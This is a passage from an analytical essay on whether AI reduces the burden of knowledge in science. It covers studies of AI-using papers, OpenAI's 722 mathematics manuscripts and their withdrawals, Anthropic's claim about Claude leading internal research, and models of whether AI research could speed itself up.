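The comparison may also exaggerate AI's effect on output. In publication records, scientists count as AI users only if they have published a paper that uses AI, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. If AI appeared at random in 0.75% of papers and had no effect on output, a scientist with 40 papers would have a 26% chance of using it at least once, while one with five papers would have a 4% chance. AI users would then look far more productive than everyone else. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage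 when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers with and without AI and measured how wide an area each batch covered. The AI batches covered 4.63% less at the median, and the same pattern appeared in more than 70% of subfields. This is a difference between the two groups of papers, and does not mean that science has become 4.63% narrower over time.

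AI papers clustered in areas with plentiful data. This could be harmless if they added to the research that would have been done anyway, but it would narrow science if AI drew scientists away from questions with little data. Comparing AI papers with other papers can't show whether AI had that effect.

The result most relevant to the burden of knowledge is that papers that used AI had 1.33 fewer authors on average, or 19% fewer. About two thirds of the reduction came from junior scientists, who mostly run experiments and analyse data. That looks more like saving labour than replacing knowledge, since teams using AI to replace outside expertise might be expected to need fewer established specialists. However, junior scientists can be specialists too.

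The study also mostly covers years before AI systems had broad knowledge. Common methods in its AI papers include support vector machines, a way of sorting data into categories, and neural networks for recognising images. Such a program can help a biologist count cells, but it doesn't give her knowledge of the chemistry literature. Even AlphaFold does one specialised job. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether copying broad expertise would lift the burden.

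### Novelty, writing and learning

Other research links AI to more original work. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and on short-term and long-term citations. New objects of study and high citations were especially common where researchers adapted AI to a field instead of importing it unchanged. The novelty measures are indirect, since an unusual combination of ideas may turn out to be useless.

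That result is consistent with Hao and colleagues' finding. If fifty laboratories each apply AI to protein data in a different way, every paper may be novel even though the fifty together cover less ground than fifty papers on unrelated subjects.

Castellacci and colleagues are more pessimistic and describe the evidence on novelty and breakthroughs as ambiguous or negative. But some of their evidence is too old to show the effects of modern AI. For example, they cite a 2023 study by Park and colleagues to support the claim that novelty and disruption have not risen, but its data end in 2010.

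Castellacci and colleagues cite a study of 2.1 million preprints in which researchers who adopted language models produced 24% to 89% more papers, depending on field and background. The gains were among the largest for non-native English speakers. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from easier writing, which is valuable but has little to do with how much researchers must learn to reach the knowledge frontier.

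AI could also lighten the burden by helping people learn faster. Castellacci and colleagues describe two experiments in which students learned to program equally well, on average, with or without a language model. Students who asked the model for solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood it better. If people in a field use AI to get solutions, fewer of them may be able to check the AI's answers.

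### 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics is a better test of whether broad machine knowledge can replace human training, because it needs no laboratory. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 sets of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in about three hours.

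The results span number theory, operator algebras, statistical physics and equations related to fluids. Hardly any mathematician could work at the frontier of all these fields. If most of the proofs are correct, they are the strongest evidence so far that one model can hold expertise that people have to divide among many specialists.

It is still unclear how many are correct. OpenAI translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step, and says some of the rest could contain errors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent group of mathematicians advised the company on the release but has not endorsed the findings.

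Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts in less than 24 hours. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. The withdrawals were a small share of the total, but no one could have read most of the manuscripts carefully by then.

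Lean reduces this work by letting a computer confirm that a conclusion follows from the statement in the program, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters. At three hours each, one system would finish 372 results in less than seven weeks. If an expert needed two months to check and understand each result, all 372 would take 62 years.

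Such results could even increase the burden on researchers. Mint reports that mathematicians have questioned whether AI-generated solutions are clear enough for others to understand and build on. Every correct proof adds to what a newcomer might need to learn, unless the newcomer can safely use it without understanding it. However, OpenAI's own August 2026 account, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, says that its AI's disproof of a conjecture in May had already inspired further work.

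### How much of AI research does AI do?

AI research also takes place largely on computers, so one would expect AI systems to help early there too. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company produced this figure itself, using its own models to make the ratings. Humans supervise the work that Claude leads.

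Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on that model's abilities and safety, finds no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This finding, too, is the company's own. The two findings could both be true, because leading a quarter of the work need not speed it up by much. Under the table's starting assumptions, research in Jones's model speeds up by only about 20% when machines take over 26% of people's tasks, if they are no better at those tasks than machines are at the ones they already do. The comparison is loose, since leading a piece of work isn't the same as performing all its tasks.

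Kirgis and colleagues ran an outside test in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, research questions from two unpublished papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

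Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. The test does suggest that engineering was no longer the main obstacle for these agents. If it still takes a trained researcher to judge which results are worth having, the burden remains for that part of the work. But Castellacci and colleagues cite a more favorable judgment, in which a manuscript written entirely by AI received review scores high enough for acceptance at a machine learning workshop in 2025.

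### Could AI research speed itself up?

Some people expect AI's contribution to grow through feedback, as better AI systems do more research and produce still better systems. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets a company run twice as many of them. Each doubling takes more work than the one before, but there are also more AI systems to do it. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research.

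| Returns to research | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48 and 96 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months |

With returns of 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half years, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues point out that real systems run into limits long before that, so growth usually follows an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows where those limits are for AI research, because its automation has only just begun.

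The feedback is much weaker if AI replaces only the staff. Suppose staff account for a third of research effort and computing for experiments accounts for the rest. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises total effort by only 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26), and progress speeds itself up only if the returns are above 3. Most of the earlier estimates lie between 0.8 and 2. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the computing that many experiments need. This would lower the returns needed for progress to speed itself up, but how much depends on how large useful experiments have to be.

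In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback loops "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration. But the loops would get stronger if AI took over more of the tasks that still need people, and Anthropic's figure, if even roughly right, rose very fast in six months.

Copying also changes the long-run limit on research, because the number of human researchers can't outgrow the population forever, while copies of a model are limited only by the cost of running them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year. If that continues for a decade, work that now takes $1 billion of computing will cost about $1,000. That is a strong assumption, and the most advanced research may keep moving to larger and more expensive models.

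AI could matter a great deal even without runaway feedback. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) distinguish ordinary innovations, whose effect on productivity growth fades once everyone has adopted them, from inventions in the method of invention, which make research more efficient and so have lasting effects. Mokyr's microscope lens is an older example of the second kind. Baily, Byrne and colleagues see suggestive signs that generative AI could belong to it too.

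Jones emphasizes bottlenecks but thinks AI could plausibly make progress 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. He calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, people would be about 50 times as well off after 150 years, instead of about 15 times at the old rate.
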